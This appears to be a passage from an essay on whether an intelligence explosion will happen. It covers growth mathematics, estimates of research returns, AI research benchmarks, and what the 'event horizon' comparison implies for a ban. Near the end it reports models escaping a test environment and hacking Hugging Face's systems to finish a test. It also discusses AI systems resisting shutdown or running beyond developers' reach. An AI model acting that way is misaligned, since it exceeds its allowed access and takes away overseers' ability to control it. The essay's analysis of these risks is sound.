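Chalmers has an answer to the objection that speeding up a dog's mind would not make it more intelligent. He describes a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if no mind could be qualitatively better than a human genius, this being would be so far beyond people that the difference between speed and quality might not matter much. This seems right, and it means that the intelligence explosion could fail in Chalmers's strict sense and still produce something most people would call superintelligence.

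A clever objection came from a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences at Berkeley, who defined a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. AI designers can enlarge the system they are designing, while teachers cannot enlarge their pupils' brains. But the parody does show that the form of Good's argument cannot establish its conclusion without facts about AI design.

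### Whether intelligence is one quantity

All of this assumes that intelligence is a single number that can go up, which many people doubt, especially for machines. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable's 167. Its successor seems just as uneven. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) described it as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted.

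Chalmers had anticipated the doubt with a version of his argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires some ability, G, such as skill at programming. An increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more G, and people must be able to create a system with more G than they have. If both conditions hold, G explodes, and so does any other ability that rises with it. This answers Walsh's distinction and Thorstad's complaint about Turing, since G can be the ability to design AI.

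The drawback is that the explosion might be rather narrow. Chalmers thought it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with G than that happiness would, and he left open how much else would rise. If G is the ability to do AI research, a model's record in mathematics matters less than its ability to detect that its own experiment is broken.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even a large rise in AI's abilities would quickly bring power over the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, slowed by safety rules, habit and the need to learn from actual use.

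Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive as a forecast about hospitals or courts. It is weaker against Good's feedback loop, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The slow economy would still limit how quickly the supply of chips and electricity could grow, so their argument supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

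### Whether one system could pull ahead

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared, about whether an intelligence explosion would happen across the whole economy or inside a single machine. Yudkowsky thought that one project, possibly a small one, could find a few deep insights and build an AI that improved itself past the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet chimpanzees have no technology comparable to ours.

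Hanson replied that innovation has almost never worked like that. He argued that most progress comes from many small improvements made in many places, which their makers sell, share or fail to keep secret. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team invented much of the modern computer interface but did not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the tools never improved the brains of the people using them, so the feedback loop was incomplete.

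Hanson thought that emulated brains might one day make the world economy double in about a month, and he expected many competitors to share in that growth. In his later commentary on Chalmers's paper, he called its conclusion too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. At that rate, three centuries would add 90 points, which might produce AI+ but falls far short of the gap between a mouse and a human.

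So far, events have fit Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. The leading models come from several companies and score within a few points of one another, and training them takes so many chips that a small, isolated team could not do it. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once an AI runs its own development, and no system has yet done that from start to finish. A three-month lead, which means little while progress is steady, could matter a great deal if AI went through ten generations in that time.

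### Which premise carries the weight

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and in particular on the proportionality thesis. The evidence of 2026 has made the first premise hard to deny, and the second requires only one small step. The third requires many steps in a row, with gains that do not fade too quickly. Chalmers suspected that the success of his argument would depend on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. Thorstad has since done so, and he shows that Chalmers's support for the thesis is weak, though not that the thesis is false.

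OpenAI now classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it may soon be possible to test the thesis directly. The number of generations over which it has to hold depends on how much each one improves on the last. A hundredfold increase in capability takes 49 generations at 10% each, or seven if capability doubles every generation.

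## The mathematics of accelerating growth

Chalmers's argument needs each gain in AI to lead to further gains that do not fade too quickly. A short equation separates growth that speeds up from growth that merely continues:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is whatever is growing, dx/dt is how much it grows per year, k is a constant, and e (not the mathematical constant 2.718) sets how strongly the growth feeds on itself. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^e. If e is 0, the growth rate stays at k however large x becomes. If e is positive, the rate rises as x rises, and if e is negative, it falls.

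### Growth that reaches infinity

When e = 0, the solution is exponential growth, x = x0·exp(k·t), where x0 is the starting value. The quantity doubles every 0.693/k years and eventually exceeds any given level, but it is finite at every date. So an exponential curve of the kind Kurzweil popularized has no mathematical singularity, however steep it looks.

For any other e, collecting the x terms on one side and integrating gives

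x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − e·k·t

If e is positive, the right-hand side shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(e·k·x0^e)

The left-hand side is 1 divided by a power of x, so it can approach zero only if x grows without limit, and this is a finite-time singularity. The cases below all start at x0 = 1 with k = 0.1, an initial growth rate of 10% a year.

| e | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 19 years | Infinite after |
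|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.56 | 2.1 | 3.8 | Never |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 6.7 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 3.3 | 400 | 20 years |
| 1 | 2.00 | 10 | – | 10 years |

When e = 0, every doubling takes 6.9 years. When e = 1, the first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half years, and the third takes fifteen months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Any positive e makes growth reach infinity in finite time, though at e = 0.01 this takes a thousand years.

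The early figures are close together. Someone with five years of slightly noisy data would struggle to tell which row the data matched, even though one row reaches infinity within five more years and another never does.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, started from the observation that most animals compete harder as their numbers rise, which slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might instead develop better technology and grow faster. They fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

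N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the terms of the growth equation, e is about 1. The typical error was about 7% over nineteen centuries, and the fit gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. The paper is full of jokes (our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, it promised, but be squeezed to death), which Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) did not convey in its headline.

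The date has now passed. The formula gives about 205 billion people for 1 January 2026 and about 60 trillion for the day before its result becomes infinite. The true population is about 8.3 billion.

The forecast looked good for a long time. The mathematician Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was higher than forecast. But the formula predicted 10.9 billion people for 2010, when the actual population was about 7 billion.

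The growth rate shows the departure from the formula much earlier than the population totals do. The formula puts the rate at roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 6% in 2010. The real rate was above the formula's in the 1960s, when it peaked at a little over 2%, and has since fallen below 1%. Better technology did keep more people alive, as the model assumed, but people who were richer, better educated and able to get contraception chose to have fewer children, which the equation doesn't account for. Biology would have prevented the predicted growth anyway, because with a year to go the population would have had to double in six months, less time than a pregnancy takes.

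The relationship had held for nineteen centuries, but it started to fail within about a decade of publication, and the failure did not show in the totals for another twenty-five years. This is a reason to be wary of any smooth historical fit, including the fits to AI data below.

The infinity is a feature of the formula, like the gap in 1/x at zero, and can't be taken literally as a prediction. Before growth reaches that point, something the formula leaves out must change its course. The formula doesn't show what that will be or how large the quantity will get first. In this case the population nearly tripled, but a different process might grow a millionfold before it meets a limit, so an infinity in the equation is not enough reason to dismiss a forecast of very fast growth.

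### The same equation for AI research

Economists who study research often use a growth law with two opposing forces:

g = c·S^λ·A^(−β)

When this law is applied to AI, A is the level of software (how much useful work AI can do on a given stock of chips), g is the growth rate of A, S is research effort, and c is a constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a version of this law.

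The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the stepping-on-toes parameter, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as A grows. If β is 0.5, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises to compensate.

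When people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies hire. If S grows at a steady rate n, software growth settles at λn/β, and it slows once hiring stops. This is how Thorstad describes research, with constant progress taking ever more effort.

Now let AI supply all the effort. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Choosing units so that S = A turns the law into

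g = c·A^(λ−β), or dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation from the start of the section, with e = λ − β. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises and the formula goes to infinity at a definite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth continues at a falling rate.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and the third takes four and a half, which four researchers write in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the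 number of researchers reaches infinity after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The tipping point in this example is a doubling of the number of papers needed. Eth and Davidson express this using r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the growth law, r = λ/β, so growth accelerates if r is above 1.

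Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of people working on it. Forethought collected these central estimates, most of them from Epoch:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
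| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most estimates of r are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, and Forethought advises particular caution about the last row, which uses jobs and degrees in computing as a stand-in for research effort. Forethought then raised the estimate, mostly on judgement, to allow for entirely new abilities and for improvements that these studies miss, such as better ways of using a model after training. Its best guess was that r is between 1 and 4.

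The speed of growth depends heavily on r. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the formula reaches infinity in less than three months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, so even a fizzle might not give governments much time.

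Later work puts r lower. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assumed that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They describe their calibration as very rough, and the estimates they list for yearly efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. Changing only that input to the 2.5-fold estimate for frontier models would lower the return to about 0.8, while changing it to tenfold would raise the return to 2.1.

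### Scarce computing power

All these estimates come from years when researchers had more and more chips. Researchers test ideas by training models, and these experiments use most of a company's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If chips, rather than people, produced most of the past progress, a million AIs doing research on a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for chips. For this reason, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed, a range that extends to both sides of the tipping point.

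How much the shortage matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. One simple assumption is that research effort is S = C^γ·P^(1−γ), where C is thinking and P is physical inputs such as chips. If P is fixed and C rises with A, then S rises only as A^γ, and growth speeds up only if γλ > β, or equivalently r > 1/γ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests γ = 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending, so r would have to exceed about 1.4. AI companies spend a smaller share on labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and a γ of one-third would require an r above 3.

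That formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If every idea needs an experiment of a certain size, extra thinking eventually adds nothing, S stops rising, and growth slows down whatever the value of r. Economists measure how easily one input can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when neither can replace the other, 1 in the formula above, and higher when replacement is easier.

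In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ for AI companies with two models and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. The alternative model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of frontier models. In it, σ is about 0 and a shortage could prevent an explosion. They had little data on computing or wages, so σ is still unknown. The alternative model may also exaggerate the problem when hardware is fixed, because without new chips companies' largest training runs would stop growing, and perhaps so would the experiments needed to prepare for them.

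Eth and Davidson list several ways to work around the shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI systems doing the research could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and extrapolate from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Training a new model can also take months, but companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

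A less familiar objection is that the growth law treats λ as a constant, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one improvement before they can design the next. Existing tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once.

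In Trammell's model, that limit can rise as the tools for dividing up research improve. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology as a whole, a slower explosion still occurs. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find where extra agents stop helping.

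### Tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked the same question about the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, computing keeps getting cheaper, and growth accelerates if computing can replace labour and ordinary capital easily enough, which again means a σ above 1. If it cannot, the tasks that computers do badly limit growth.

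Nordhaus looked for signs that a take-off had begun and concluded that the singularity was not near. If a take-off had begun, productivity and wages should be growing at an increasing rate, capital should be taking a larger share of income, and computers and software should be making up a larger share of capital. Most of the tests were negative, and productivity growth in particular had slowed. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in capital were both rising, but so slowly that the take-off would still be many decades away.

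These tests are good at detecting a singularity in national accounts, but they would probably be late to detect one inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues show how software progress could accelerate without economic output doing the same, if AI gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. The economic figures they cite would not have suggested to Nordhaus that a singularity was near. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

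Automating research probably isn't enough by itself to make growth take off across the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of research on advanced AI and economic growth, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This singularity is again a point where a formula goes to infinity, and is best read as a forecast that growth will speed up sharply within those six years.

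### Measurements of AI doing AI research

If chips are the scarce input, the most valuable researcher is the one who learns the most from each hour of computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability, which it calls experimental research taste. The test has eight unpublished research tasks in areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, and can last at most 120 hours in total.

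Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts with experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that matches that attempt's final score in 20 hours of computing instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

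After the break, the multiplier still follows an exponential curve, only a steeper one, so the data do not show growth that feeds on itself. A finite-time singularity would need the doubling time to keep shrinking, and a single break cannot establish that. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final scores, they found no break, and scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two results are compatible because progress on a task usually flattens out, so a slightly better researcher can reach an old score in far less time without finishing far ahead.

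The tasks are also tidier than most research because each can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

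TasteVal does not test how well models choose what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. The estimated rate for other humans is 77%, and a coin toss would give 50%.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions to look for original ideas, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most combined known methods or adjusted a standard recipe. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, which weakens this result as evidence against AI researchers. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power for either group to invent much.

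Putting the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, raises the probability that improving research taste alone produces a singularity from 51% to 88%. It also brings the median date for superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in a large company's research as it does on a single chip.

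Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole feedback loop instead. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points over the previous year or so, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gain, though they also expect the gain per point to be rising. The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate of r used to calculate it. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, all else equal, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be enough.

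## What the event horizon comparison says and where it fails

An event horizon involves no infinity, unlike the singularity in a growth formula, and someone crossing it may notice nothing. People who write about AI borrow both terms, sometimes for the same thing. They use "event horizon" in two ways that have very different consequences for a ban.

### Horizons and singularities in physics

For a black hole that has no spin or electric charge, the event horizon is a sphere of radius

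r = 2GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the hole's mass and c is the speed of light. The Sun's mass gives a radius of about 3 km, and the Earth's a little less than a centimetre. Getting out of the sphere, or sending a signal out, would mean travelling faster than light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Newton's physics, in which a star could be heavy enough to hold back its own light but a rocket with powerful engines could still leave.

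The main danger to someone falling into a black hole is the difference in gravity between head and feet. At the horizon of a black hole with the Sun's mass, that difference is about two billion times the gravity at the Earth's surface. The difference at the horizon decreases with the square of the black hole's mass. At the horizon of the black hole in the galaxy M87, which has 6.5 billion times the Sun's mass, it is far too small to feel, so an astronaut would cross without noticing. A distant observer would never see the crossing, because light from the astronaut would take longer and longer to reach the observer.

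In a non-spinning black hole of that size, the astronaut would reach the singularity at the centre within about 28 hours of crossing the horizon, however she used her engines. General relativity cannot describe what happens at the singularity, but it still works at the horizon.

### Why no measurement finds the horizon

A place is inside the horizon if no signal sent from it will ever get far away, so the horizon's current position depends on what falls in later. *New theoretical approaches to black holes* (2008) describes a calculation in which two shells of matter collapse one after the other. The first shell forms a black hole, whose horizon stays still for a while and then starts to grow before the second shell reaches it.

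The horizon's position depends on what falls in later, but this needs no influence travelling backwards in time. A flash of light that starts just outside the old horizon would have escaped if nothing else had fallen in. But the second shell falls past the light and increases the hole's radius, so the light is now within that radius. The flash therefore started inside the horizon all along.

A horizon can form even where there is no gravity. Suppose an astronaut floats at the centre of a hollow shell of light that has as much mass as the black hole in M87 and is closing in from every side. She feels no pull from the shell, but she becomes trapped about 18 hours before it shrinks to its critical radius. No warning could reach her before the shell does, because it would have to overtake the light.

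Physicists disagree about how much this matters. According to *Singularities, black holes, and cosmic censorship* (2021), many object to a boundary that no local measurement can locate, while others see nothing wrong with the definition. In practice, they can manage without the exact boundary. *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?* (2026) notes that its position can be approximated from conditions near the hole. *Black holes reconsidered* (2011) uses the term "stand-in horizon" for the place where the horizon would be if a simplified model of the hole stayed true forever.

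### A limit of prediction or a point of no return

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both used "event horizon" to mean the date beyond which present models give no useful forecast. Other people use it to mean a point after which nobody can prevent some outcome.

A point of no return and a limit on prediction are separate ideas. A pilot who has used most of the fuel flying out over an ocean cannot get back, but can predict fairly well where the aircraft will come down. A gambler cannot predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but can leave the table.

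An event horizon is a much better comparison for a point of no return than for a limit on prediction. It blocks signals from inside, but people outside can still calculate what happens there. Nobody receives signals from the future, so if a lack of signals were enough to make a horizon, every future event would lie beyond one. Physical models do break down at the singularity, so Vinge's 1983 image of the centre of a black hole suited his point.

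### What Altman and Musk meant

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He can hardly have meant a limit on prediction, because the post is full of forecasts and he wrote in it that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". He expected 2026 to bring systems that could produce new insights, which has come true at least in mathematics, and he thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

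Fortune (2025) interpreted the horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman himself described a more modest process, in which AI tools were helping people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided.

Altman probably meant a point of no return, but only for the arrival of superintelligence. He wrote that the least likely part of the work was over. He treated the consequences as still open, since he asked for a solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want) and for society to decide on "broad bounds" for the use of AI. In July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said "We're now, like, in the singularity". He also promised to make sure that other companies' "quite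 terrifying" visions did not come about, which makes sense only if people can still influence the outcome.

Altman's remark in his post that life past the event horizon was "much less weird than it seems like it should be" matches the physics, since the same would be true for someone who had crossed a real one. But he also described progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. No date on such a curve is special, so the curve gives no reason to put a horizon in 2025 rather than 1995.

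In early 2025 Musk posted "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", which the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'* treated as a warning. The post is too short to show which sense of the comparison he intended, and he may only have meant that something big was about to happen. In January 2026 LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported him as saying on a podcast that the singularity was "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".

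Two months later, at a conference that Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026) dates to 11 March, he gave the other meaning. When the host asked whether democracy could keep up with AI, Musk answered that "it's called the singularity for a reason" and that what happens is hard to predict, according to the transcript published as StationLM's *Elon Musk* (2026). He added that the logo of Grok, his company's chatbot, shows the halo around a black hole, and that it is hard to know what happens "inside the singularity". In physics this would be the inside of the event horizon, since the singularity has no interior.

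Earlier in the same conversation, Musk called a tenfold larger economy in about ten years "a fairly comfortable prediction", barring a world war. That would take growth of about 26% a year. The two remarks conflict if he meant that nothing about the future can be predicted, but they are compatible if he meant that people can forecast the size of the economy and not what it will be like to live in.

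By July Musk was describing a point of no return without comparing it to a black hole. "I can't see any way to really stop this incredible momentum," he told *The Economist*, according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He added that even if a stop button existed, people probably should not press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance. Yet he proposed in the same interview that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Like Altman, he seems to think people can steer AI even if they cannot stop it.

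Musk has also come to use "singularity" very loosely. In February 2026, he applied it to a social network for AI agents, according to Ma (2026), *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. On 22 November, he applied it to an improvement in Tesla's driving software and announced that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived, according to a forum post by srmanuel (2026), *Welcome to the Singularity*. The announcement is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding, published the same month, that no model it tested met the standard for its own employees.

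### Where the comparison fits

| Feature of a black hole | Prediction limit | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that crosses can come back | No bearing on forecasts | Fits |
| The crossing can go unnoticed | Poor fit, since failed forecasts eventually show | Fits |
| Nobody can locate the horizon from within | Poor fit, for the same reason | Fits, though people can look for signs |
| Its position depends on later events | Does not fit | Fits in part |
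| Outsiders can know the hole's mass, charge and spin | Contradicts total unpredictability | No counterpart |
| It does not recede as a traveller approaches | Usually fails | May fail |
| Nothing done inside can lead out | No bearing on forecasts | Fails while people can still change course |

This dependence on later events can also arise in ordinary policymaking. Suppose that a worldwide ban takes two years to negotiate and works by controlling specialised chips, but that in eighteen months somebody will discover how to train a superintelligence on ordinary computers. Then the last date for starting the negotiations was six months ago, and nobody can know it yet. The negotiators are in much the same position as the astronaut inside the shell of light, but unlike the astronaut they may still have a way out, because they might negotiate faster or governments might restrict the research before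 anyone makes the discovery.

Observers outside a real black hole can still learn some things about it. General relativity completely describes a black hole that has settled down by its mass, charge and spin, and astronomers can work out the mass from the orbits of nearby stars. So the physics doesn't support the idea that people can know nothing about what lies beyond a horizon. If anything, it suggests that a few large quantities might stay predictable when the details do not, as Musk assumed about the economy.

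A forecaster's limit also tends to move. Someone who can see ten years ahead can see to 2036 in 2026 and to 2040 in 2030. This limit resembles the horizon at sea, which a ship never reaches, so it makes little sense to announce that humanity is past it. Vinge's limit is fixed at the date when somebody creates a superhuman mind. If that happened in 2040, and foresight did fail then, the range of useful forecasts would shrink from fourteen years in 2026 to four in 2036.

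The largest difference is that physical law determines where a black hole's horizon is, regardless of what anyone believes. A political point of no return depends on what people are willing and able to do, and beliefs can change that. If enough governments become convinced that nobody can stop superintelligence, none of them will try, and the belief may come true as a result.

### What each meaning implies for a ban

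A limit on prediction doesn't prevent a ban, because legislators can forbid companies to build a superintelligence without knowing what it would do. Some would count their ignorance as a reason to forbid it. They do need to know about the chips, buildings and companies involved, but these exist before the limit, so legislators can investigate them now.

If the point of no return for an outcome has already passed, a ban cannot prevent that outcome, so anyone who says it has passed should say which outcome they mean. People are very unlikely to give up AI altogether now that more than a billion of them use it, but that does not make superintelligence unavoidable. If Musk was right in November that superintelligence had already arrived, a law could no longer prevent the first one. It could still order the owner to switch that system off, but this would work only if the system did not prevent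 the shutdown.

Musk's remark in July, "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't", is also only about what he could do himself. Several governments acting together might be able to stop something that one person or company could not. Competition makes each company's restraint less effective, but a ban is meant to bind the competitors too.

Uncertainty about whether the point has passed is a weak reason for doing nothing. If a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a ban would still be in time, the expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the ban were certain to be in time. The government has to estimate whether that benefit outweighs the ban's drawbacks before it can dismiss the idea. Altman and Musk also run companies whose most ambitious work a ban would stop, so their claims that it is too late should not count for much without evidence.

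### What would show that the point has passed

Fast progress alone would not show that AI development has passed a point of no return. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, because of the same property of exponential curves that Altman described. But a point of no return depends on whether people can still stop something, and they can test some of that directly.

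Musk has cited mathematical results and AI systems that hacked outside computers as signs of the singularity, according to Live Science. The mathematical results are evidence of ability, but the hacking is more relevant. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find material that would help them complete the test. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft blamed incompetent security and saw no sign of a singularity. Even if the incident is more worrying than he suggests, losing control of a model during a test is much less serious than losing the ability to switch it off.

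An AI system that kept running on computers its developers could not find or shut down would be much stronger evidence, as would a published method for building a superintelligence with equipment anyone can buy. It would also count if the governments that control the chip supply seriously tried to halt training and failed, though critics could say they had not tried hard enough. A successful halt would be more conclusive, because it would prove that the point of no return had not passed when the halt began.

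The nearest thing to such a test so far is small. ABC News reported that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release a model called Mythos because people could use it to get around cybersecurity protections, and that by June the company had made an equally powerful model available to some customers. A company can evidently hold a model back, in this case for about two months, but this is weak evidence about whether governments could hold back every company for years.

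At present, people can only estimate the last date when a ban would be possible, by assuming that some model of AI progress will stay correct. That date serves as a stand-in for the event horizon. As long as training a frontier AI system requires large numbers of specialised chips in a few companies' data centres, a model of progress based on those facts puts the date in the future. A discovery that made the chips unnecessary could prove the estimate wrong.

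## Whether prediction fails once machines are smarter than people

People also use "event horizon" for a limit on prediction, and the case for such a limit comes mainly from Vinge. He never laid it out step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. People forecast events by working out in their heads what the actors involved will do.
2. Nobody can do this for an actor much more intelligent than themselves.
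3. Once superhuman minds exist, they will largely decide what happens.
4. So forecasts of what happens after that will fail.

Vinge came to this view as a writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, quotes a note in which he recalled trying to write a story like the one he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought that all writers of technically careful science fiction were running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans.

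A novelist has a harder job than a forecaster, though. To write a superhuman character, the novelist has to invent plans better than any the novelist could think of. A forecaster who only wants to predict whether the character will end up rich doesn't need to work out those plans.

The argument also works differently for Vinge's two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind thinks as a person does, only faster. Vinge imagined one running a million times faster than its keepers, so that one of their days would give it about 2,700 years to think. A forecaster might understand its motives but would not know what it had discovered by the end of that day. A strongly superhuman mind thinks better than people do, and a person might be unable to follow its reasoning even with unlimited time. The second premise is mainly about this kind of mind. Nobody has observed one, so the evidence has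 to come from narrower skills.

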